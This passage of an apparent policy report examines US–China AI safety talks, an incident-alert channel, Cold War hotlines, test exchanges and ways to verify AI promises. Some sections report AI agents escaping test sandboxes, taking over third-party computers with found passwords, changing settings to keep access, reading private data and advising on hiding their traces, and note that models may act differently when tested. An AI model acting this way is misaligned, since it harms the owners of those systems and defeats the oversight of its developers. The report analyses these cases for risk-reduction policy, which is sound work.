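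A channel for warnings about the sender's own models would also miss some dangerous mistakes. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts one that CNN had reported. In spring 2026 an American military analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report, which indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The armed forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. Asking Beijing might have exposed the error, although American commanders could have feared that a question would reveal their plan. The channel should at least allow questions as well as warnings.

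### An American agent in a Chinese network

In January 2026 Anthropic gave an early version of its Claude Opus 4.6 model a hacking exercise and told it that it had no internet connection. Because of a setup error, it did have one. The model got out of the test environment and took control of someone else's computer using a password it found in a file. It then changed the system's settings so that it could return, and it also read one person's private information. Wu (2026) reports in *美企披露又一起AI模型侵入第三方系统事件* that Anthropic discovered the case in August and disclosed it on 9 September.

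Suppose the computer had belonged to a Chinese power company.

**Who would know first?** Perhaps nobody knew about this break-in for seven months. Anthropic missed it in July, when it reviewed more than 141,000 test records and found three similar break-ins. In two of those three cases, the victims had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). The victim can also be the first to know. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face announced the attack about a week before OpenAI said that its agent was responsible, according to ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI autonomous AI agent escaped security test and hacked Hugging Face* (2026). During that week, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but did not say whose agent it was.

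The American government might be the last to learn of an AI incident. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, points out that some recent break-ins came to light only because companies reported them. Al-Sayed, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, considers a channel between governments pointless unless they also regulate AI companies and hold them accountable. That goes too far, since a government can still pass on what a company chooses to tell it, though only after the company does so. Australia, an American ally, did not learn of the June break-in until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

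The American company could disclose the break-in directly to the power company, much as Anthropic notified its three victims in July. Under Chinese rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report sufficiently serious cyber incidents to the authorities within an hour. The Chinese government might therefore hear about the break-in from the victim before the American government had sent anything, so the company and the American government would need to send their messages together. If the test was part of the American government's classified programme, the company would also need permission to describe it. Under China's data and secrecy laws, any useful reply would have to come from an authorised official.

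**What would the message say?** Based on the January case, it might read:

> On 14 January, from about 02:00 to 05:30 UTC, an AI model under test at an American company entered the server listed below without permission. The company had told the model that it was offline. The model used a password it found in a file, changed two settings to keep its access and read one employee's personal details. The company discovered this yesterday. It has kept the records and attaches instructions for undoing the changes. No American government agency directed the model or received data from it. Our duty officer can answer questions.

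The Chinese recipients could check most of this message against the server's records, but they could not check the sentence about government agencies, which they would care about most.

Beijing could not tell an accident from an attack by the model's behaviour alone. A spy would also change settings to keep access. Anthropic's models got in through common weaknesses, such as poor passwords, that human hackers exploit too.

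The best evidence that an intrusion was accidental would be a warning sent before the power company had noticed it. A spy agency would rarely want to reveal undiscovered access, because the victim would then remove it. Such a warning is therefore more credible, although an agency might give up one way in to protect several others. A warning that arrived after China had complained would be much weaker evidence.

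Much depends on what Beijing thinks an attacker would do, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Chinese analysts find the break-in themselves and initially think there is a 20% chance it was an accident. They also believe Washington would send a prompt warning after 80% of accidents.

| If Washington would also send a false warning after | Chance of an accident, given a warning | Chance of an accident, given silence |
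|---|---|---|
| 10% of attacks | 67% | 5% |
| 60% of attacks | 25% | 11% |

A warning changes the analysts' minds in the top row but hardly affects their judgment in the bottom one. The last column shows a risk that a channel would create. Once Beijing expects to hear about accidents, silence makes an attack seem more likely, but American officials may be silent because the company hasn't checked its records yet. If the analysts knew that companies found only one accident in five quickly enough to give a prompt warning, silence would lower their estimate of the chance of an accident only slightly, from 20% to 18% in the top row. The two governments should therefore tell each other how long companies usually take to discover such incidents.

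One public reaction from Beijing is mildly encouraging. In September, China's Ministry of State Security wrote about OpenAI agents that had reportedly taken over a German programmers' wiki and posted more than 10,000 messages there, including advice on hiding their activities. The ministry presented this as a failure of AI safety, according to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks* (2026). But the victim was German and the case was already public. If the ministry had found agents in a Chinese power company discussing how to hide their traces, it might well have suspected American spies.

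American officials would find it just as hard to believe a Chinese warning. On 4 December the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to break into several American agencies' networks, including some that the CIA and FBI use, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). If Beijing had reported the next day that a Chinese company's test had gone wrong inside an American network, few people in Washington would have believed it.

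A misjudgment could have very serious consequences. Al-Sayed notes that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review leaves open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects, and that the networks that control nuclear weapons are entangled with other military systems.

### Why the Moscow hotline worked

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet diplomats in Washington relied on a telegraph company's messenger to get messages to Moscow, according to a 2024 Lawfare article that proposes a hotline for AI. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963.

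The US–Soviet hotline's first major use in a crisis came during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces mistakenly attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards it. Soviet commanders could have concluded that the United States was joining the war. Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate, and Kosygin passed the message on to Egypt.

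That message resembles an AI incident alert because it explained an alarming event before the other side could misread it. But Johnson knew where his own aircraft were, and Soviet forces could watch what they did next. An American president may not know that a company's model is inside a Chinese network, and Chinese officials may not be able to see what it is doing there. Operators in the two capitals also exchanged test messages every hour, so they knew the line worked and someone would read what they sent.

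The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which work around the clock and exchange short messages in fixed formats about matters such as missile launches. Al-Sayed thinks that writing similar formats for AI would force governments to work out technical and organisational questions they have so far avoided. However, each government used the centres to report on weapons it owned, an advantage that an AI channel would lack.

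### Unanswered calls to Beijing

The United States and China set up a hotline between their leaders in 1998, but calls on it went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, according to Elmgren and Koh.

On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed without permission on the Chinese island of Hainan, where the authorities detained its crew of 24. Calls on the hotline again went unanswered. A 1998 agreement between the two countries provided for talks on safety at sea and in the air, but it did not include an emergency phone number. The American ambassador negotiated the crew's release after 11 days, with a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the unauthorised landing.

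Chinese officials had reasons to wait. They needed to find out what had happened from a pilot's wingman and a local air base, and agree on who was to blame. They also held the plane and its crew, so they had less to lose from delay than Washington did. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network, China would similarly hold the server and its records, and Washington would be anxious to explain.

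When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on five other subjects, including climate change and drug trafficking. Elmgren and Koh would put the AI channel in civilian agencies because military contacts may be especially vulnerable to political disputes. This would probably help only a little, since most of the subjects suspended in 2022 were civilian.

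In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, which connects the two defence ministries. The Chinese side did not connect the call, and China's defence ministry later said the shootdown had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Kimmel fears that China might treat an AI hotline the same way in a politically sensitive case. Even in calm periods, the telephone link requires 48 hours' notice for a call, so it would be of little use while an AI agent was spreading through a network.

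These cases are an imperfect guide because each began with a public quarrel in which taking the call could have looked like giving in. Chinese officers have listened to reassurance and given warning when neither required them to back down in public. In October 2020 and January 2021, Li Zuocheng took calls from his American counterpart, General Mark Milley, America's top military officer, who assured him that the United States was not about to attack. In September 2024, China gave the United States some advance notice before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific.

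An AI alert can also be sent in writing, so a duty officer in Beijing could receive it and pass it on even if no minister wanted to speak to an American official.

### Why Chinese officials may not pick up

Many Chinese officials think crisis lines encourage the American behaviour that causes crises. They have often told American officials that such a line is like a seat belt for a speeding driver. They argue that if American planes stayed away from China's coast, they would not collide with Chinese fighters and nobody would need to call. Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, argued similarly in Singapore in June 2023 that the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign ships and aircraft to keep their distance.

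The argument also applies to AI. A Chinese official could say that American companies should stop testing hacking agents on machines connected to the internet, and that a channel might let them keep taking risks as long as they reported each incident. This objection has some force, since Anthropic suspended tests that could reach the public internet only after the break-ins. Requiring every alert to include what the company had changed to prevent another incident could help answer it. China would have to do the same after an accident at a Chinese company.

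The Chinese system also discourages quick answers. The leadership may not have met yet, and an official who picks up the phone without instructions may say something it later rejects. Not answering can also be deliberate. Elmgren and Koh describe China's neglect of the Defense Telephone Link in 2022 as part of a broader signal of displeasure. They also report an American concern that China would demand concessions for joining an AI channel, though they think it would have less reason to do so if both governments felt equally threatened.

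Beijing does show signs of feeling threatened. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. After the Beijing summit in May, Xi called for good use of diplomatic and military communication channels, but he did not promise that Chinese officials would answer an American call during a dispute.

### Practice before a crisis

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that the two governments need to get used to talking before a crisis occurs. The hourly tests of the Moscow hotline support this argument. Officials who have exchanged many routine messages know each other's vocabulary and can recognise an unusual message. In the invented numbers above, a long record of honest reports about small accidents would also make a warning about a large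 one more believable.

*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) cites experts who see room for agreed protocols on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite the mistrust. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) proposes regular meetings to write definitions and notification procedures, and to review each incident afterwards. It uses the 1998 maritime talks as a model because narrow, regular meetings have lasted. But China cancelled those talks, among others, in 2022, and they did not resume until April 2024. Regular meetings make a channel more useful, but they do not guarantee that it will be open in a crisis.

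### How to tell whether it works

The number of alerts would be a poor measure of the channel's success. A year without any could mean that no incidents occurred, that companies missed the incidents or that officials did not report them.

The channel would have an early success if a named office in each country acknowledged a test message within an hour, even at night and on a public holiday. Next, one government could report a small accident that the other had not discovered. The recipient would tell the owner of the affected computer, send back a technical question and not use the admission for propaganda or sanctions. That would give the sender a reason to report the next accident. The two governments could also measure how long each company's report took to reach the other government, and whether that time was falling.

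For a serious incident, the United States and China could agree that the recipient of a warning would check it against its own records before accusing anyone or retaliating, unless the damage was still spreading. A Chinese investigator might still conclude that the Americans were lying, but the channel would have worked if the investigator reached that conclusion by examining the evidence.

The hardest test for the channel would be an AI accident during a dispute over Taiwan, with other talks suspended. The channel would work better than the hotline did in 2001 if a duty officer in Beijing still acknowledged the warning and sent it to someone who could read the server's records.

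## What can talks and exchanged information achieve without a binding agreement?

Talks and exchanges can help both countries test AI models properly and show each government whether the other understands the dangers. They cannot make either government slow down, and they give little protection against one that lies. Exchanges are most likely to work when the country sharing information benefits even if it gets nothing back, because such exchanges require almost no trust. By early December 2026, the American side had said it expected to share testing methods with China, but neither government had reported doing so. Unofficial talks have run since 2019 and produced shared definitions and proposed limits, though it is hard to prove that they changed government policy.

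### What the two governments could exchange

People in both countries suggest starting with methods for testing models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the new dialogue would include sharing them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In May, Xiao's *Beyond the AI Race* had proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation. Cai Cuihong, who works on AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, would add incident reports, deepfake detection and ways of tracing where online content came from. Cai's list appears in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China.

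Testers might measure a model's hacking ability by planting a weakness in a sealed copy of a company network and counting how often the model finds and uses it. For a biological test, they might have two groups of students plan a laboratory procedure, one with the model and one with only a search engine, and compare the plans. The score depends heavily on the method, because a model that has the ability may still fail if the testers give it poor tools and too little time.

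Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, wants the two countries to discuss this problem and how to build a sandbox (a sealed environment for running a model) that actually contains the model. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) compares such tests to crash tests for cars, but notes that a model can change after it goes on sale, when the developer updates it or users discover new things it can do. Neither country has standard tests yet, so each could still learn from the other's mistakes.

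Regulators could compare rules as well. China has extended its system of registration and testing from online content to companion chatbots and, more recently, agents. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues that American officials could learn from how the system runs without copying its censorship. Chinese researchers could learn from American work on the safety of frontier models, which started earlier.

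Xiao also proposes joint or parallel exercises. In a parallel exercise, each government would separately work through the same fictional incident, such as an AI agent shutting down a port's computers, and then they would compare their decisions. They might find that one team had called it an attack and the other a fault. Neither government would have to reveal its real emergency plans.

Joint testing goes a step further, because both countries would examine the same model. An open-weight model is the obvious choice, since anyone can download it. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes led a joint test of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, and found that small differences in method could change the results. MacCarthy and Schonander regret that the network of institutes behind the test did not include China.

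American testers would need a Chinese partner. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). But a technical partner may not have the authority to decide anything. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts nine American agencies and offices that help govern frontier AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for testing models or deciding whether to release them. China has a similar problem, with responsibility divided among its internet regulator, several ministries, the police, the intelligence service and the armed forces.

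### What became of the 2023 list

These ideas date back to at least 2023, when OpenAI and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on confidence-building measures for AI. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) gives the workshop's list of six measures.

| Measure proposed in 2023 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
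| Crisis hotlines | The United States and China promised an incident channel in September 2026 but have published almost no details |
| Sharing incidents | AI companies have disclosed some of their own; the two governments have no known exchange |
| System cards, which describe a model's uses, limits and test results | Common among leading American developers, rare among Chinese ones |
| Watermarks and proof of origin for AI-generated content | China has required labels since September 2025; the two countries have no joint standard |
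| Joint red teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) and table-top exercises | American companies opened models to public red teaming in August 2023; no official US–China exercise is known |
| Sharing datasets and tests | Some laboratories publish tests that anyone can run; the two governments have no known exchange |

Companies and governments have therefore tried most of the measures on the list, but Washington and Beijing have tried almost none of them together. None of the institutions named in the proceedings is Chinese, although some participants stayed anonymous, so the list may not reflect what Beijing would accept. The participants also left out cyber risks because other forums already dealt with them, but hacking by AI agents has since become one of the two governments' main shared worries.

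Shoker and colleagues acknowledged that outsiders can rarely check a system card, because it often describes a version of the model that only the developer can use. They also noted that rival states may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do. The proceedings therefore recommend combining the cards with joint red teaming.

Suppose a Chinese developer reports in its model card that its model solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks, but American testers download the model and get 40%. The developer may have lied, or it may have given the model worse tools than the testers did. The Americans could ask for the developer's test set-up and run it themselves, which would usually show which explanation is right. If the model were closed, they could not run it at all. This problem is growing because, according to MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*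 (2026), China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed.

Disclosure can also be one-sided. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies from several countries promised to publish how they would manage severe risks. None of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments by the following year, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which also calls compliance elsewhere "patchy".

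Some Chinese institutions do publish their safety work. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab released a risk management plan with Concordia AI, as well as test results for frontier models. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking. The think tank's willingness to publish bad results for its own country's models is a better sign of honest testing than perfect scores would be.

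### AI safety in parallel

Sheehan calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks of its own AI because it thought its own security required this, whatever the other did. Each would make the important decisions at home. Talks would help both sides build safer systems and see what precautions the other was taking, and any binding agreement would be a bonus.

The approach does not depend on trust, which Sheehan considers unrealistic and unnecessary for now. It aims to build confidence in the other side's understanding of the technology and its risks, rather than in its intentions. American officials should not simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a danger "very seriously", but Sheehan thinks a long conversation often shows whether the other side has done serious work.

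If a Chinese delegation says it tests whether models try to evade human control, an American engineer can ask how the testers know that a model isn't behaving well just because it has noticed the test. Someone who has run such tests can describe what they tried, what failed and what they still can't explain, but a delegate with only a prepared statement will soon run out of answers.

Talks are useful because governments tend to assume the worst about each other when they lack information. Officials in either country have one more reason to hurry if they think the other country's laboratories do no safety testing.

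Technical exchanges also have limits. People who understand a test well also know how to fake its results. The engineers in the talks may know nothing about what the army or the Ministry of State Security is building, so they can build confidence only in the work they can describe. Sheehan accepts that understanding a risk doesn't guarantee action, and would combine what officials learn in the talks with an analysis of China's interests.

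The parallel approach works best for precautions that are worth taking even if the other country does not take them. A Chinese laboratory that stops its agent from escaping a test environment protects Chinese networks even if American laboratories do nothing. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was probably a precaution of this kind. But a country that delays a more powerful model may lose its lead if the other does not wait. Sheehan concedes that the parallel approach might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

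Talks could also give governments an excuse to delay action. In principle, Sheehan's approach should avoid this because neither government would be waiting for the other. But on 8 September Bessent dismissed a pause in AI development, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", the Center for American Progress reported. American officials already treat Chinese behaviour as a reason not to act at home, and slow talks could strengthen that habit. However, the dialogue did not stop Washington from acting on chips in November.

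Sheehan would reject an offer from Chinese officials to do more on safety in return for weaker export controls. He argues that a half-hearted concession to a foreign government would not solve a problem that needs years of attention. However, the structure of the official talks makes such bargaining tempting. China's commerce ministry said that follow-up work would continue within the trade consultations where the first session took place, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same officials could therefore discuss tariffs and model testing on the same day.

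### Can a shared test help someone build the capability?

Sheehan admits there is sometimes "a fine line" between working out how to test for a dangerous ability and working out how to build it. He favours techniques that add much more safety than capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States should want even its adversaries to use it.

The rule is sensible but difficult to apply, because nobody can measure safety and capability on one scale, least of all before the other side has used the technique. It may be easier to consider each part of a test separately. The general design, such as comparing people who have the model with people who don't, reveals very little. The questions reveal more, since the laboratory steps that testers consider important are also the ones an attacker needs to master. The tools and instructions that get the best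 performance out of a model can be the most sensitive part of a hacking test, because they make the model better at hacking.

Officials could therefore exchange the design freely, choose the questions carefully and keep the best tools to themselves. Sheehan similarly suggests moving to broader discussions of method if direct technical exchanges seem too risky. The two countries' scores would then be harder to compare.

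Shoker and colleagues were less worried in 2023. They treated safety and performance as separate fields of research, so states could cooperate on safety and keep their performance research private. The history of AI does not fully support this separation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give answers they prefer, grew partly out of safety research and also helped turn language models into popular products.

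China's security services also make it harder to share tests. Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Lab, chairs a Chinese standards group on AI safety. At its first meeting, on 31 March 2026, he called for exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's test results, AI Safety in China reported. One of the group's vice-chairs comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and another from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which American researchers have linked to the Ministry of State Security. An American official who gave the group a good hacking test would have to assume that Chinese spies would read it.

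Chinese officials would have the same worry, since the National Security Agency has a role in the American testing framework. Some Americans say openly that they value talks as a source of intelligence. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, argued in July that without dialogue the United States would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). A Chinese official who read this would have good reason to send cautious people to the next meeting.

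### How ambitious should the talks be?

American commentators disagree about whether officials should merely compare notes or also accept limits.

MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts to meet regularly to exchange information, without bargaining. They would start with three dangers: hacking, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable models that could cause catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. The experts would compare ways to test models for these dangers before release and ways to reduce them. Red lines and limits on releases might come up after a gradual process had restored a minimum of trust.

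MacCarthy and Schonander quote the analyst Paul Triolo, who thinks the dialogue could become a "crisis management mechanism" in which the governments set red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is more than the next phase of the dialogue can deliver.

Their caution seems right for some of Triolo's subjects. A red line on model theft would require the two governments to agree on whether distillation is theft, which they have been arguing about all year. A red line against AI-enabled attacks on hospitals would be easier to write. It would also address a government's decision to attack, which a technical exchange on better testing can't restrain.

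Chris McGuire, the former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would limit both countries, so those agreements face the full problem of distrust. But he agrees with MacCarthy and Schonander that the talks should exclude export controls.

R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* takes nearly the opposite position. The American think tank supports crisis channels and voluntary norms but wants the United States to sign nothing binding. It fears that finance ministries will negotiate formal commitments and measurable targets because these look good at a summit. According to China Daily, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, also rejects arms control as a model for now. He says the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He would discuss standards, principles and guidelines instead.

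MacCarthy has argued for both modest and ambitious aims. In an essay of his own, published on 14 July, the same day as his article with Schonander, he presents exchanging information as the first step towards compulsory safety certificates. A neutral technical body would set standards for cyber risk, biological weapons and loss of control, and auditors would test every model against them, including Chinese open-weight models. China might adopt a similar system or "piggy-back off the US system".

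That last option would probably fail in Beijing. Cai says China would not accept risk assessments or compliance rules "defined unilaterally by the US". She also warns that AI security should not become an excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. If American officials hope technical talks will lead to common certificates, they would do better to write the first test standards with Chinese experts than to present finished ones.

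### Proposals for slowing the frontier

The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to address the speed of AI development. It did not expect a treaty, but proposed five results that would help the two governments start to discuss "pacing", which means slowing development enough for safety work to keep up. The September summit produced one of these results and part of another.

| Proposal | Result by early December 2026 |
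|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | The governments agreed to set up an incident channel |
| A definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down | None published |
| A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | The governments set a month for more talks, but their accounts do not mention pacing |
| A joint declaration that both will publish research on alignment and control | None |
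| A joint statement by the two presidents on loss of control | None; each government issued its own summary |

The think tank suggested opening the September session with an American technical briefing on how an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, followed by questions from Chinese officials. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, had argued that honestly showing China what American researchers observe is "a huge way to influence China". The briefing would give away little, because the case was already public, and the Americans could learn from the questions how well the visitors understood it.

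The proposal on research deserves the most attention because one country can act on it alone. Alignment research tries to make models pursue the goals their makers intended, and control research tries to prevent harm if they do not. The Center for American Progress argues that neither kind of research gives a country a lasting advantage, and that keeping a good method secret raises the chance that someone else will build a dangerous system. Even if only American laboratories published, Chinese developers might use the methods in open-weight models that people download worldwide, including in the United States.

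The argument for publishing is stronger for some kinds of research than for others. A method for detecting that an agent has left its test environment helps almost everyone, but a method that makes a model follow complicated instructions more reliably also makes it a better product and possibly a better weapon. Detailed descriptions of a monitoring system might help an attacker avoid it. Laboratories would have to decide case by case, so a promise to publish "the latest research" would still let them withhold a lot.

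The Center for American Progress thinks the Chinese Communist Party has a selfish reason to discuss pacing, because a runaway American model could cause chaos in China and threaten the party's rule. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) is more sceptical, finding that Chinese regulators still concentrate on information security and content, and that proposals based on loss of control over AI are unlikely to get far. The state-affiliated think tank that tested coding models also ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. Joint work against criminals who use AI for hacking or for biological and chemical weapons has better prospects.

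The American government was not eager either. Before the September talks, Reuters reported that Washington had suggested asking the two countries' AI laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. The Center for American Progress considers self-policing inadequate after the summer's incidents. A lack of Chinese interest is therefore not the only obstacle to pacing, and exchanging information will not overcome the reluctance on both sides unless what officials learn changes their view of the danger.

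### What unofficial talks have produced

Scholars and scientists have discussed these subjects for much longer than officials have. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of Track II talks on AI and international security since October 2019. Each side also published three reports on AI terminology, according to Xiao and colleagues. Concordia AI has counted twelve Track II channels in all, few of which concentrate on the most advanced models. Between 2022 and early 2024, eight dialogues on AI took place between China and Western countries. Some were "Track 1.5" talks, which officials also attended, and only two of the eight dealt mainly with frontier AI safety.

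The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings together leading computer scientists from China and the West. At their meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI systems, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and that none should help someone design weapons of mass destruction. IAPS, an American think tank on AI policy, notes that some of the signatories came from companies. Their signatures matter because leaders of Chinese AI companies had seldom spoken publicly about catastrophic risks.

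The most promising possible example of unofficial talks influencing government policy is the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons, a subject those talks had covered for years. But the United States had already adopted the statement's rule for its own forces in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Unofficial talks may have helped to persuade the Chinese government or to find acceptable wording, though the published summaries of the Lima meeting do not mention them. AI Safety in China instead credits the official Geneva dialogue, but the evidence is mainly that the dialogue came before the statement.

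The incident channel is a similar case. Shoker and colleagues recommended hotlines and incident sharing in 2023, and Xiao called for an incident mechanism four months before the two governments agreed to one. But the break-ins of summer 2026 gave officials a strong reason to adopt one even without these proposals.

Work on terminology has had less visible success. After three rounds of reports on what AI terms mean, the two governments still use different names for their dialogue and have not published a definition of an incident. No government has adopted the Beijing red lines as rules for its own laboratories.

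The main result so far may be a group of people who know the subject and each other. Brookings says Track II talks let participants explore questions before governments have settled their positions, which is useful when a minister needs a proposal at short notice. Some Chinese participants also advise their government or hold official posts, so ideas from the talks can reach the government without a public record. An article from Tsinghua University's centre for international security (CISS) says experts have already discussed many of the technical questions and the main obstacle is now political. It calls on governments not to add new sanctions or technology restrictions before the talks, which is what Washington did in November.

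Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, says an official dialogue matters because it gives Chinese participants a "green light from the top". Unofficial talks cannot provide that approval, and without it a Chinese engineer has little reason to risk saying anything interesting to a foreigner. Other governments can keep up some contact with China when Washington and Beijing are not speaking. Britain and China began a formal AI dialogue in 2025, which AI Safety in China described as a possible channel to the West while the American talks were stalled.

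### Starting with low-risk items

Chan would begin with "selective sharing" and avoid long negotiations over what each side must disclose. The two governments could first discuss incidents that are already public and add to the exchange as they went along. Combined with the ideas from the 2023 workshop, this suggests an order that begins with the least sensitive information:

1. Each government names the office that reviews powerful models and lists the abilities that trigger a review.
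2. The two sides discuss public incidents and explain what they changed afterwards.
3. They exchange tests based on public information and run them on the same open-weight models, perhaps one from each country.
4. They work through the same invented accident separately, compare their decisions and later hold an exercise together.
5. They exchange results for models that companies have not yet released.

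Shoker and colleagues recommend the first step because it reveals so little. The US government, which has refused to publish its framework for reviewing models, would still have to change its policy. The Chinese government would have to say whether any office reviews models that only the army or the intelligence services use. A refusal by either government would be informative, because neither could plausibly claim that naming an office would expose its technology.

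The third step would produce the first results that both sides could check. If the two teams tested the same model and got very different scores, they would have to compare methods, and each would learn how carefully the other worked. Shoker and colleagues suggest trying such exchanges early, while the material is still public. They expect sharing to become riskier if models begin to discover new dangerous compounds.

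The two sides can reciprocate at each step without disclosing the same things. American testers can already download many Chinese models, but Chinese testers cannot download the leading American ones. A fair exchange might therefore give China more documentation about closed American models and the United States more information about how Chinese regulators test models and use the results. Cai's objection to American frameworks suggests the two sides should design the forms together, even if this takes longer.

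The governments would also need a rule for deciding when to take the next step. They might do so after two meetings at which both sides delivered what they promised and neither used the other's material in a propaganda campaign or to justify sanctions. If one side delivered something useless, the other could stay at the current step without ending the talks. This rule would help keep the exchange useful to both sides, which Godek and Elmgren count among the conditions for a lasting dialogue.

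The fifth step is much harder than the others. Results for an unreleased model would show a rival how far ahead a laboratory was, and perhaps which software its new model could break into. American companies would have to agree, and a Chinese company would need official permission. The recipient would also want proof that the results were genuine and complete, which would require verification. Until the two governments can verify results, they could limit the fifth step to a short warning that a coming model has crossed a danger level they both recognise, without explaining how.

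## Which promises about AI could be verified?

Promises about large amounts of computing power are the easiest to verify, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and often hundreds of people. Inspectors could already count chips and compare records if governments let them in, but most of the technology for confirming what the chips have computed is years away. A ban on certain kinds of research would be much harder to check. Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in control of weapons, but nobody has a reliable way to check that they do. Any promise is hardest to verify at military and intelligence sites, which are probably the sites that worry the other side most.

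### What an outsider could see

A foreign inspector can check a promise only if breaking it leaves evidence within the inspector's reach.

| Promise | What an outsider could observe | Chance of verifying it |
|---|---|---|
| To declare large training runs | Chips, electricity use, computing records and staff | Fair at sites the inspectors know about |
| To limit or report chip stocks | Production, deliveries and the chips themselves | Good for new chips, fair for existing ones |
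| To test models before release | Test records and, for open-weight models, the model itself | Good for open-weight models, fair for closed ones |
| To ban some kinds of research | Staff, code and the larger experiments | Poor |
| To keep humans in control of weapons | Published rules, training and exercises | Very poor |

The ratings in the last column are rough judgments, and they assume that each state lets the other's inspectors in.

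Chips are the best place to start verification because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If inspectors recorded every new chip at the factory and followed it to a known data centre, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. A US–China agreement would also have to cover Chinese chip factories, such as SMIC's.

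Existing chips are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million chips without a known owner. An inspector could also know who owns the chips without knowing where they are. The largest data centres stand out on satellite images because of their cooling equipment, but small ones look like ordinary buildings.

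Promises to test models before release are easier to verify for open-weight models than for closed ones. Inspectors can repeat a developer's tests on an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed model could test a harmless version and release another. Inspectors could guard against this by comparing a digital fingerprint of the tested model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model, with the fingerprint of the model in use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that even an authentic test can miss the danger, because the science of testing models is at an early stage.

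### The six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, July 2025) is the most detailed public plan for checking large-scale AI work. It divides the task into four questions: whether the declared computing happened as described, whether it followed the rules, whether the declared data centres did any other computing, and whether the country has data centres it hasn't declared.

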